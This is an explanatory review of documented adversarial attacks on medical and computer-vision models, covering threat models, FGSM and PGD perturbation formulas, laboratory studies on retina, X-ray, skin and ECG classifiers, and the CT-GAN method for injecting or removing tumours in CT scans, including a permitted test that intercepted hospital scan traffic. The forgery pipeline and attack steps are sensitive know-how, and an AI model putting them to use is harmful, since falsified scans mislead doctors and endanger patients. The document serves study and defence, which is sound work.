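# Documented Attacks on Machine Learning in Healthcare and Computer Vision

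## What an attack on an image-reading system is

Machine-learning models now read many of the images that people and machines act on. In hospitals they mark suspected tumours on scans, in banking apps they compare a customer's face with the photograph on an identity card, and in cars they detect lanes, signs and pedestrians. During training, a model learns to make these judgements from thousands of labelled examples rather than from rules written by people. It stores what it learns as weights, a long list of numbers that determines its output for any new picture.

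An attack on an image-reading system is a deliberate attempt to make it err, stall it or extract private information from it, through what the model reads or what it has learned. The field that studies these attacks, adversarial machine learning, is older than modern image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early instances to work on spam filters in 2004. Images became a central focus after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could mislead the neural networks then used to classify pictures.

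### From the patient to the decision

When a patient has a chest CT, the scanner measures how X-rays pass through the body, computes a stack of cross-sections and writes them to a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. A DICOM file holds the pixels and a header that gives the patient's name, the date and the machine's settings. DICOM is also a network protocol that scanners, archives and workstations use to exchange these files. The scan travels over the hospital network to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores it and delivers it on request. A diagnostic program may receive the scan, rescale and crop the image, run the model and return an output such as a score of 0.83 for "nodule present" and a box around the suspicious spot. A radiologist looks at the scan and the box and writes a report, which a surgeon acts on.

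An attacker can intervene almost anywhere along this chain. Someone with access to the scanner can change its settings. Someone with access to the image file, whether on the scanner's disk, in transit or in the archive, can change its pixels or header. How hard that is depends on the hospital's network. Whoever supplied the training data or the weights may have corrupted the model months before the scan. An intruder can also leave the image alone and rewrite the output or the report. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, consider this last route more plausible, because altering a scan undetected takes considerably more effort than editing the medical record to the same effect.

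Road vehicles and face checks use the same chain of steps but have different weak points. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes the chain in general terms: a sensor or data store supplies the input, software processes it, the model produces an output, and a person or another system acts on it. In the paper's example, the model outputs "stop sign" and the car stops, with no one checking the output as a radiologist would. An attacker at the roadside can rarely reach the image file inside the car, so he usually has to alter the scene, for instance by putting a sticker on the sign. In a smartphone identity check, the attacker may own the camera. He can hold up a false face, such as a mask or a photograph (a presentation attack), or replace the camera's signal with prepared video before it reaches the recognition software (camera-feed injection).

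The model is only one part of the system an attacker faces. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes this its first observation, and adds that in some products an input may never reach a model because a simpler filter has already handled it. So an attacker who fools the model may not fool the system, and the system can fail even when the model works as designed.

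### Prediction, training and extraction

Most research concerns attacks at prediction time, which the literature also calls evasion. The attacker leaves the weights as they are and changes the input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model gives a wrong output, and the perturbation is the change added to it. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write the definition as

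x̂ = x + δ, with f(x̂) ≠ y and d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

Here x is the original image, δ the perturbation, f the model and y the correct label. The last condition limits d, the distance between the original and altered images, to at most ε (epsilon). This distance is commonly the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 2 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, no pixel may become lighter or darker by more than two steps, a change the eye will not notice.

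Some attacks at prediction time are not subject to this limit. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that misleads a model wherever the pattern appears in the scene. Models that take text along with images are also open to prompt injection, in which words or other content in the input affect the model as if they were instructions from its user.

Poisoning takes place during training. The attacker alters the data the model learns from, and the damage appears later, in a model its owner believes is sound. A backdoor is a special case in which the model learns a hidden rule that makes it err only when a chosen trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of the image, is present. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker both to plant a rule in the training data and to get the trigger into an image later.

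Extraction attacks take information from a trained model without changing its diagnoses. The attacker sends queries to the model and studies the answers to learn whether a particular patient's scan was in the training set, reconstruct images from that set, or build a copy of the model.

Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by the property they violate: the integrity of the outputs, the availability of the service, or privacy. Attacks at the same stage can violate different properties. Poisoning can violate integrity by making a model wrong about one chosen patient, or availability by making it too inaccurate overall to use. Attackers can also reduce availability at prediction time, with inputs that force the model into unusually long and intensive computation.

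### What the attacker knows, wants and can touch

Claims about an attack mean little without a threat model, the list of assumptions security engineers use to describe an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate which pixels to change, and in which direction, to alter the output most. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption, but it lets researchers test a system against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights. The attacker can query the model repeatedly and adjust the image based on the outputs. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per image, and some work even when the model returns only its final label and no score. Alternatively, the attacker can build the adversarial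 example on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one, which is known as transfer. Many authors use "grey-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

An attack's success depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. Raff and colleagues cite a 2021 evaluation under realistic conditions, in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded in at most 33% of cases, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. That ratio will not hold for every model, but it is reason enough to check how much the attacker knew whenever a high success rate is reported.

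An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong answer, and a targeted attack tries to cause a particular one. Targeted attacks are much harder against a model that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Against a model that only decides between "cancer" and "no cancer", the two are the same on any single scan, because there is only one wrong answer. They differ over many scans, because an attacker may want only one kind of error. For example, someone who wants to bill for unnecessary treatment benefits only from errors that make healthy patients look ill.

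The attacker's access sets the practical limits of an attack. An attacker who can edit the image file can make changes that are exact to the pixel. A pattern printed and placed in a street has to work despite distance, viewing angle, lighting and the camera's limitations, so it is usually larger and easier to see. An attacker who controls the training data may not control the labels, and must then poison images that still carry their correct labels.

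### Grades of evidence

Reports of attacks fall into three grades. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack a research model, usually with a public collection of images. In a field test, they attack a real product or, with permission, a live site. In a criminal case, real offenders carry out the attack.

MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses a similar scale. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) calls a technique "feasible" when it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" when it has worked in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack by security testers) or on a realistic system, and "realized" when a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that users can now filter the catalogue by this scale to separate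 mature threats from emerging ones. The scale grades techniques, but a technique that offenders have used against one kind of system may have been shown to work only in the laboratory against another, so attacks on systems that read scans, faces and road scenes have to be graded case by case.

Each grade of evidence addresses a different question, so the grades should not be added together. A laboratory result shows that a model can err and how small a change is enough to cause the error. It does not show whether the rest of the product would have caught the error, though a field test can. Only criminal cases are direct evidence of whether anyone would bother to attack. Most of the literature consists of laboratory work. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks or defences that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and found that 63% dealt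 with computer vision and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the standard laboratory threat model, in which an attacker modifies images from a test set, applies to deployed vision models.

Raff and colleagues define a "real-world" attack more strictly than most. They count an attack only if it hit an organisation that did not want it and the perpetrator meant harm, and they conclude that supposedly real cases often fail this test. In some cases, the attacker had an easier way to achieve the same goal or would have gained nothing. In others, academics had attacked a live product without malice, or had told the vendor, who then fixed the fault.

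Evidence from criminal attacks also has limits, mainly in measuring how often the attacks succeed. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in research papers. These examples are good evidence of what offenders do, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because the sample excludes pages that the detector confidently passed.

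### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted. It can change a great deal depending on the denominator. In the invented figures below, researchers attack two models with the same 200 scans and count any error as a success. Every scan a model misread before the attack stays misread afterwards.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
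| Scans misread before the attack | 40 | 80 |
| Scans misread after the attack | 120 | 120 |
| Success rate over all 200 scans | 60% | 60% |
| Success rate over scans first read correctly | 80 of 160 = 50% | 40 of 120 = 33% |

The attack broke twice as many correct readings in model A as in model B, but its success rate counted over all scans is 60% against both. Most of model B's 60% consists of scans it already misread. Counted this way, a perturbation with no effect would score 20% against A and 40% against B. Read literally, the formula of Dong and colleagues permits this count because it requires only that the output be wrong, and an image the model already misreads meets that condition with δ = 0. The rate over correctly read scans isolates the attack's effect, while the fall in accuracy (from 80% to 40% for model A) is closer to what a hospital would notice.

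Repeated attempts also inflate the figure. If each try has a one-in-ten chance and the tries are independent, an attacker allowed ten tries per image succeeds on about 65% of images. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for generative AI, where some studies count single attempts and others count the best of many. It likens comparing such rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Its conditions for a fair comparison also apply to images. Both rates must estimate the same quantity, and each must measure it accurately.

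Medical studies often report AUROC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two diseased scans score 0.9 and 0.6, and two healthy ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect model reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5. If an attacker pushes both diseased scans down to 0.1, every pair is in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0. A value near 0 is therefore worse than guessing, because the scores still separate diseased scans from healthy ones but rank them in reverse.

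### Three borderline cases

An attack is by definition intentional. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of research by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), likewise excludes natural shifts in the data. If a scanner drifts out of calibration and produces slightly darker images, so that the model misses tumours, the patient is no better off than after an attack, but the error doesn't count as one. The same images would count as an attack if a technician had darkened them on purpose to mislead the model. An investigator who has only the image file may be unable to tell which happened.

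Ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files until the victim pays, is clearly deliberate. When it shuts down a hospital's image archive (PACS), the diagnostic model stops working because it receives no images, which could loosely be called a violation of availability. But the attack does not work through the model's inputs or anything it has learned, and the archive would be just as unusable if the hospital had no such model. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity, and ransomware is an attack of that kind. Such a case still has some value as evidence, since an intruder who can encrypt an archive may also have been able to alter its contents.

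The printed photograph is the hardest of the three cases to classify. A man holds a picture of someone else up to a face-recognition camera, and the system lets him in. He has computed no perturbation, and the model has arguably made no mistake, since it matched the face in front of it to the right person. The error lies in the wider system, which treated a match as proof that the person was present. The act is still an attack, because it is deliberate and works through what the model reads, but the photograph is not an adversarial example in the sense of the formula above, because no one altered an original input. The literature mostly agrees that this is an attack. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020) lists a photo placed in front of a camera among physical attacks, next to the adversarial patch. Vassilev and colleagues count the use of images and videos of other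 people as real-world evasion. They cite the identity service ID.me, which in the second half of 2020 found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with these methods, masks and deepfakes in order to claim unemployment benefits.

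## Small pixel changes that mislead diagnostic models

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) turned the field's attention to images and gave adversarial examples their name. Szegedy and colleagues found such examples for every network they studied.

Their method was a search. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network output l:

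minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here f is the network, m is the number of pixels, and ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change across all of them. The last condition keeps every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An exact answer is hard to compute, so the attack used a standard optimiser to approximate it. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of unrelated altered photographs "ostrich", although they looked the same as the originals.

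The paper also reports a control test with random noise on handwritten digits. One small network still read every training digit correctly with random noise of average size 0.1, but misread every digit after a tailored change of only 0.058. In the same experiments, adversarial examples built on one model also misled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. Even between two networks of nearly the same design, the rate was 7% in one direction and 20% in the other.

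### How the perturbation is computed

The original search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

L is the loss, which training minimizes. It is large when a model with weights θ gives the correct label y a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function turns each rate into +1 if brightening the pixel raises the loss, or −1 if darkening it does. Multiplying by ε then makes the change to each pixel as large as the bound allows.

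The attack uses the same kind of gradient calculation as training, but it changes the image to raise the loss instead of changing the weights to lower it. Anyone who has the weights can therefore compute the perturbation about as easily as the developer computes a training step.

A single step assumes that the slopes at the original image stay the same all the way to the bound. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and measures the slopes again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. With the current image marked at each step, the formula is

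xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with α = 2 and ε = 5. Three steps upward would take it to 106, but the projection limits it to 105.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. If they are right, accuracy under PGD is a better measure of a model's robustness than accuracy under the one-step method, which can miss errors that a longer search finds.

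### A worked example

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the large number of pixels in an image. Their argument is simplest for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results into a score.

A grey image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1. An attacker can change each pixel by ε = 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps, brightening pixels with positive weights and darkening those with negative weights. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.005, each change raises the score by 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001 on average. These small increases add up to 50,176 × 0.0001, or about 5.0.

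The classifier turns its score s into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of −2.44 gives an 8% probability of disease. Adding 5.0 to that score raises the probability to 93%.

If the signs are random instead, most contributions cancel out. The sum of n random terms of +1 or −1 is typically about √n in size, and √50,176 is 224. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is therefore 224 × 0.0001, or about 0.02, which moves the probability from 8.0% to 8.2% at most. Random noise would have to change each pixel by about 4.5 to typically shift the score by 5.0, but pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

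These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how any real product would behave, because diagnostic networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks are still close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. Their one-step method treats the network as linear, and its success supports the argument.

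### Are ordinary image artefacts as dangerous?

In a recent audit, *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) trained DenseNet121, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers, to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. They used 600 images for training and attacked the model on 150 with a one-step gradient method. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% at a perturbation size of ε = 0.021, the smallest they tried, and to 34.7% at ε = 0.3, about what guessing would give. At the smallest size, the model did worst on scans of healthy patients, where accuracy fell from 78% to 42%.

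The figures are rough because they come from only 150 images. The 95% confidence interval around 62.0% runs from 54.2% to 69.8%, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 64.0%, with twice the perturbation. The initial drop is still too large to put down to chance.

The paper also argues that scanner calibration differences, JPEG compression and transmission faults change pixels by comparable amounts, so clinical systems "may already be operating in their adversarial danger zone". This inference considers only the size of the change. In the worked example, two changes of identical size shift the score by 5.0 and by 0.02, because only one lines up with the weights. The audit did not test random noise or real artefacts, so the fall to 62.0% is not evidence of how either affects a model.

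Real artefacts are not always random, however. For example, a calibration error may brighten the whole image. If 60% of the weights in the linear example were positive, brightening every pixel by 0.02 would shift the score by about 1.0 and raise the probability from 8% to 19%. That shift is a fifth of the attacker's, but far larger than random noise produces. The harm an artefact does depends on the model and has to be measured.

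Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) made such a comparison for random noise eight years earlier, in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*. They tested three networks that classify skin lesions into ten types and three that outline structures in brain MRI scans. They ran each network on clean images, images with random noise and adversarial images. They matched the noise to the attacks by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. The skin scores below are accuracies. The brain scores are Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines, with 1 for a perfect match.

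| Network | Task | Clean | Random noise | Attacks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | Skin | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| InceptionV4 | Skin | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MobileNet | Skin | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SegNet | Brain | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| U-Net | Brain | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| DenseNet | Brain | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The attacks did more harm than the noise in every row. For DenseNet, noise lowered the score by 0.01 and the attacks lowered it by 0.19. But noise alone accounted for well over half the damage to MobileNet and SegNet, so some networks are fragile even when nobody is attacking them. The averages understate the strongest attack on the skin models. FGSM left InceptionV4 at 41% to 45% accuracy, while the two weaker methods left it at 68% to 78%. The brain results come from about five test scans, since the whole collection held only 27.

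One result in the audit hints that its own model may be fragile in this way. Gabriel and Yusuf blurred the attacked X-rays to try to remove the perturbation, but accuracy fell further, from 61.3% to 34.7%. Blur is an ordinary defect, and this model apparently handles it badly. But Gabriel and Yusuf did not report results for blurred clean images, and blurring can change a pixel near a sharp edge by far more than 2%. The general claim therefore fails on the present evidence, though a hospital would still have good reason to test its own model with the artefacts its scanners produce.

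### Three diagnostic tasks in 2018

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known medical experiment, which dates from the same month as that of Paschali and colleagues. It covered three tasks in which machine learning had recently had prominent successes: checking retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes) serious enough for referral, chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and close-up photographs of skin for melanoma. The researchers built a classifier for each task by taking a ResNet-50, a common network design, already trained on everyday photographs and training it further on public medical images. The classifiers performed roughly as well as the published systems that had inspired them.

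The attack on each classifier used 20 iterations of PGD at ε = 0.02, always targeting the wrong answer. The paper's formula uses ε for both the step size and the bound. Taken literally, it would move every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the limit in the first step. The text defines ε as the maximum permitted change, so the step size is better written as α, as Dong and colleagues do.

For the black-box test, the researchers built the adversarial images on a separately trained substitute model, then used them against the target model. They also pasted adversarial patches onto images at varying positions and angles. The control was a "natural" patch made from the real image that the model had most confidently assigned to the attacker's chosen class. Each table cell gives accuracy, with AUROC in brackets.

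| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, white-box | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Natural patch | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |

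When the attacker had full knowledge of the weights, PGD made the models misclassify every image, so the choice of denominator does not affect the result. The models' average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%, higher than their confidence on clean images, so a rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a radiologist would not have caught the errors.

The black-box figures need more care because the attacker, though lacking the target's weights, had correctly guessed its architecture and used the same one for the substitute. Finlayson and colleagues considered that realistic, since most medical image classifiers of the time used one of a handful of standard designs. Transfer tests by Paschali and colleagues suggest that an attack keeps most of its power even when the guess is wrong. The one-step attack cut MobileNet's accuracy on skin lesions from 80% to 21% when the substitute was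 another MobileNet, and to 28% or 34% when it was one of the two Inception networks. However, all the networks in that comparison had started from weights trained on the same collection of everyday photographs, and a product developed from scratch might resist transfer better.

The natural-patch control shows that the adversarial patches did more than cover part of the image. A patch cut from a real melanoma image could plausibly push a model toward a melanoma diagnosis, yet it left accuracy on skin images at 67.5%, compared with less than 2% for an adversarial patch. The natural patch still impaired the model on chest X-rays, where accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 92.1% but AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, close to chance. Accuracy can stay that high with such a low AUROC only if one class makes up most of the test set, because a model that nearly always predicts the common class is then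 usually right.

Finlayson and colleagues judged the PGD images indistinguishable from the originals by eye but did not report a test with independent readers. They ran the experiment in a laboratory on models from 2018 and did not attack a commercial product or a hospital network. The experiment showed that high accuracy on clean scans gives no protection against attack, and they used it to argue that billing fraud could give someone a motive.

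### What counts as a small change

A limit on the change per pixel is mathematically convenient, but it does not always match what an expert would notice. In electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity, for example, standard PGD moves neighbouring points on the curve up and down abruptly, leaving small square steps that no heart would produce.

*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting irregular heart rhythms. The attack averages the perturbation over neighbouring moments in time and optimises the smoothed version. The researchers worked with 8,528 single-lead recordings, the type that smartwatches make. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test tracings that the network had first read correctly. For patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular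 rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, the researchers aimed for the answer "normal".

Two specialist physicians then compared 250 pairs of original and altered tracings. On average, they judged that 246.5 pairs belonged to the same diagnostic class, which confirms that the attack had not changed the medical content. They also tried to tell the altered tracing from the original in 100 pairs, and succeeded 95% of the time with standard PGD and 62% of the time with the smoothed version. Guessing would give 50%, so the paper's description of the changes as imperceptible is slightly too strong. A cardiologist with no original for comparison and no reason for suspicion would find the changes harder to detect.

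*ECGadv* (2019) reached a similar result but measured the size of a perturbation by how smooth it was. Most of the people surveyed found the resulting changes harder to see than those made with the usual distance measure. Cardiologists who classified 48 shuffled tracings, including both originals and altered versions, gave every altered tracing the same label as its original.

Han and colleagues also asked whether such examples are rare, isolated pockets that random sampling would hardly ever find, as Szegedy and colleagues had pictured them. They made 1,000 versions of one altered tracing by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misread all of them. Across the test set, 87.6% of the adversarial tracings still misled the network after the group added noise. This agrees with the worked example, since random noise barely moves the score in either direction and so rarely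 causes an error in a clean tracing or corrects one in an altered tracing. Slight noise in a recording device would therefore give little protection against such an attack.

An attacker can also change only a few pixels, but by any amount. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Tsai, Lin and Lee, 2023) describes attacks that alter one or a few pixels in skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels allows about 842 billion one-pixel changes, far too many to try in turn, so the attack uses an evolutionary search. The search keeps 100 candidates, combines them, and retains those that most reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. This is a black-box attack because it needs the model's confidence scores but not its weights. The search runs for at most 100 rounds, or roughly 10,000 queries per image.

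They report that most medical images could be turned into adversarial ones. The linear account cannot easily explain this, because in the worked example, changing one average pixel from black to white would shift the score by only 0.005. A one-pixel attack must therefore exploit either an image already close to the decision boundary or a pixel that affects the score far more than the others do.

Attackers can also choose which parts of an image to change. Ma and colleagues found that perturbations of medical images were easy for software to detect, partly because they spread well beyond the diseased area. *LatAtk* (2025) addresses this with an attack that concentrates the changes on the lesion and is designed to transfer between models.

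### Tissue slides and newer models

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, tested whether vision transformers were harder to mislead than the convolutional networks used in older diagnostic models. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles and relates each tile to all the others. On clean slides of tumour tissue, the transformers performed as well as the convolutional networks, and they were far harder to mislead in both white-box and black-box attacks.

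Newer work makes that result look less reassuring. Pathology has since moved to foundation models, large networks (mostly vision transformers) that developers train on up to millions of slides and then reuse for many tasks, such as detecting and grading cancer. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026) reports that a single fixed noise pattern degrades these models, including some that the attackers had not used to build it. It also notes that the feature that lets a transformer relate distant parts of a slide can spread an attack's effect.

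The PGD attack of 2018 computed a new perturbation for each scan, so the attacker had to have the scan first. With a universal pattern, the attacker computes the noise once and can then add it to any slide. Because many diagnostic tools may share one foundation model, a pattern that disrupts that model could affect all of those tools. The attacker would still need a way to alter the image files.

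*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), a review, cites earlier experiments in which an even smaller perturbation, ε = 0.004, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammography and 6.4% on MRI. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, that is about one brightness step in 255, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

The same ε can represent changes of different sizes in two studies, so values are comparable only after checking the pixel scale. In one demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues, ε = 0.007 also meant a single brightness step, because the network rescaled its inputs to a wider range. The DenseNet121 audit found a drop of 27 points at ε = 0.021 with a one-step attack, while the 2018 classifiers fell to zero at 0.02 with 20 steps. Differences in the models, the pixel scale and the strength of the attack could each explain that gap, so it does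 not show that diagnostic models have become more robust.

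## Forged and fabricated medical images

A forgery changes the finding in a medical image. The attacker adds a tumour that the patient does not have, or erases one that she has, so the doctor and the model both see the same false picture. A perturbation of a few brightness steps, by contrast, leaves the tumour on the scan, and a radiologist can still see it even though the model misses it. In a fabrication, software generates the whole image.

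A forger also needs no weights, substitute model or queries, because a model that is good at finding real nodules will usually find a convincing fake one too. The model works as designed and correctly detects a nodule in the image, but the patient does not have one. The limit ε on the change per pixel does not apply, and a radiologist who checks the model's output against the scan will see the same nodule.

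*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) explains why CT scans are difficult to forge by hand with ordinary editing software. A scan is a stack of hundreds of cross-sections, so a false tumour has to look right in three dimensions. Tumours usually grow attached to nearby tissue, and each scanner leaves its own noise pattern, which a tumour copied from another scan would not match. The radiologist may also read the scan immediately, which leaves no time for manual editing. Mirsky and colleagues built a program that forges scans automatically in milliseconds.

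### How CT-GAN alters a scan

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. During training, the discriminator gets better at telling the two apart, and the generator gets better at producing images that the discriminator classifies as real, so the generated images become increasingly realistic. After training, the generator can produce images without the discriminator.

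CT-GAN uses a variant of the generative adversarial network that fills in missing parts of an image. In training, the researchers blanked out the middle of a real tissue sample, and the generator filled the gap. The discriminator received the blanked sample together with either the original or the filled version. It could therefore easily detect a filling that did not match the surrounding tissue, so the generator learned to produce matching ones.

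A CT scan of the lungs can contain more than 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. That was far too many for the GANs of the time, so the program works on one small cube after another:

1. It chooses a place. To remove cancer, it runs a nodule detector and takes the largest nodule. To add cancer, it takes a spot inside a lung.
2. It cuts out a small block around that place and rescales it to a cube of 32 voxels per side, because scans differ in their proportions.
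3. It raises the contrast and blanks out the central 16 × 16 × 16 voxels, an eighth of the cube.
4. The generator fills the blank, guided by the tissue that remains around it.
5. The program reverses the rescaling and the change in contrast. Rescaling leaves the tissue too smooth, so the program adds noise that matches the patient's own scan, and then blends the edges.
6. It pastes the block back and starts again. A removal ends when the detector finds no nodule wider than 3 mm, and an injection after at most four nodules.

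The generator's training samples alone determine whether it produces a tumour or harmless tissue. Mirsky and colleagues trained one GAN on 169 nodules between 10 and 16 mm wide, a size that can indicate cancer, and another on 867 harmless nodules under 3 mm. They flipped, shifted and rotated the samples to make 11,323 and 58,089 training cubes, respectively. The original samples all came from a free public collection of 888 scans, and each GAN took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card. An attacker would therefore need neither private medical data nor expensive equipment.

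### The test with three radiologists

The researchers gave three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, the same 100 scans, 70 tampered and 30 authentic. The radiologists read the first 80 without any warning about tampering. Of these, 30 had injected cancer, 30 had their cancer removed and 20 were untouched. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases where it had been injected and declared the patient healthy in 94% of the cases where it had been removed. They agreed that a third of the injected cases needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. On the untouched scans they raised no false alarms and missed one patient with cancer in 30 readings, so their errors came almost entirely from the tampering.

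The radiologists then learned of the attack and examined the other 20 scans, half of which had been tampered with. They still misread 60% of the injections and 87% of the removals. One radiologist had noticed a pattern that revealed several forgeries. But the three also mistook real findings for fakes, and they had little confidence in their decisions.

The results section of the same paper gives higher rates of 99.2% and 95.8% without a warning, and 70% and 90% with one. These averages appear to include the screening model as a fourth reader. After the warning, the radiologists made 15 readings of injected scans and got nine wrong, which is 60%. If the model got all five wrong, the total is 14 of 20, or 70%. The same calculation produces the other three higher rates.

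The paper's detailed table doesn't quite match the 94% success rate for removal. That rate implies that the radiologists still found cancer in five of the 90 removal readings, but the table lists nine. The model still found cancer in four of 30. Even by the table's numbers, removal worked 90% of the time against the radiologists and 87% of the time against the model.

The 60% figure is far less certain than the 99% figure because it comes from only 15 readings, nine of which were wrong. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 80%, and it should be wider because all three radiologists read the same five scans. The test is good evidence that unsuspecting radiologists accept such forgeries, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much a warning helps.

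The screening model had won a million-dollar competition for lung cancer diagnosis in 2017. Mirsky and colleagues report that it misdiagnosed every patient whose scans they had tampered with, although they had not tuned CT-GAN against it.

Another experiment tested whether the GAN was necessary. The researchers pasted ready-made nodules into ten healthy scans, mixed these with ten scans of real patients and asked one of the radiologists to find the fakes. The radiologist found all ten but also marked three of the real scans as fake. Mirsky and colleagues contrasted this with CT-GAN, "which succeeds nearly every time". That comparison is too generous to CT-GAN, because its success rate of nearly 100% comes from radiologists who were not looking for fakes, and this one was. The fair comparison is with radiologists who had been warned, and CT-GAN still deceived them more often than not.

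### The hospital network

To forge a scan, an attacker has to reach the file between the scanner and the radiologist. Mirsky and colleagues tested whether an outsider could do this, with a hospital's permission. They entered the radiology department after hours and connected a small device between the CT scanner's workstation and the image archive network, which took 30 seconds. They could then control the device by radio from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images.

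The scanner sent each scan over the network twice. One copy went unencrypted to an internal viewing service. The other went to the archive over a connection that used an encryption protocol, but its contents were still readable. Within ten minutes, the device had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

The researchers reported the faults to the hospital and to its software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations worldwide. The supplier replied that its hospitals do not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". Some older scanners and databases cannot encrypt at all, and some hospitals wrongly assume that a network without a direct internet connection does not need encryption. Other archives are reachable from the internet, which affects how likely such attacks are.

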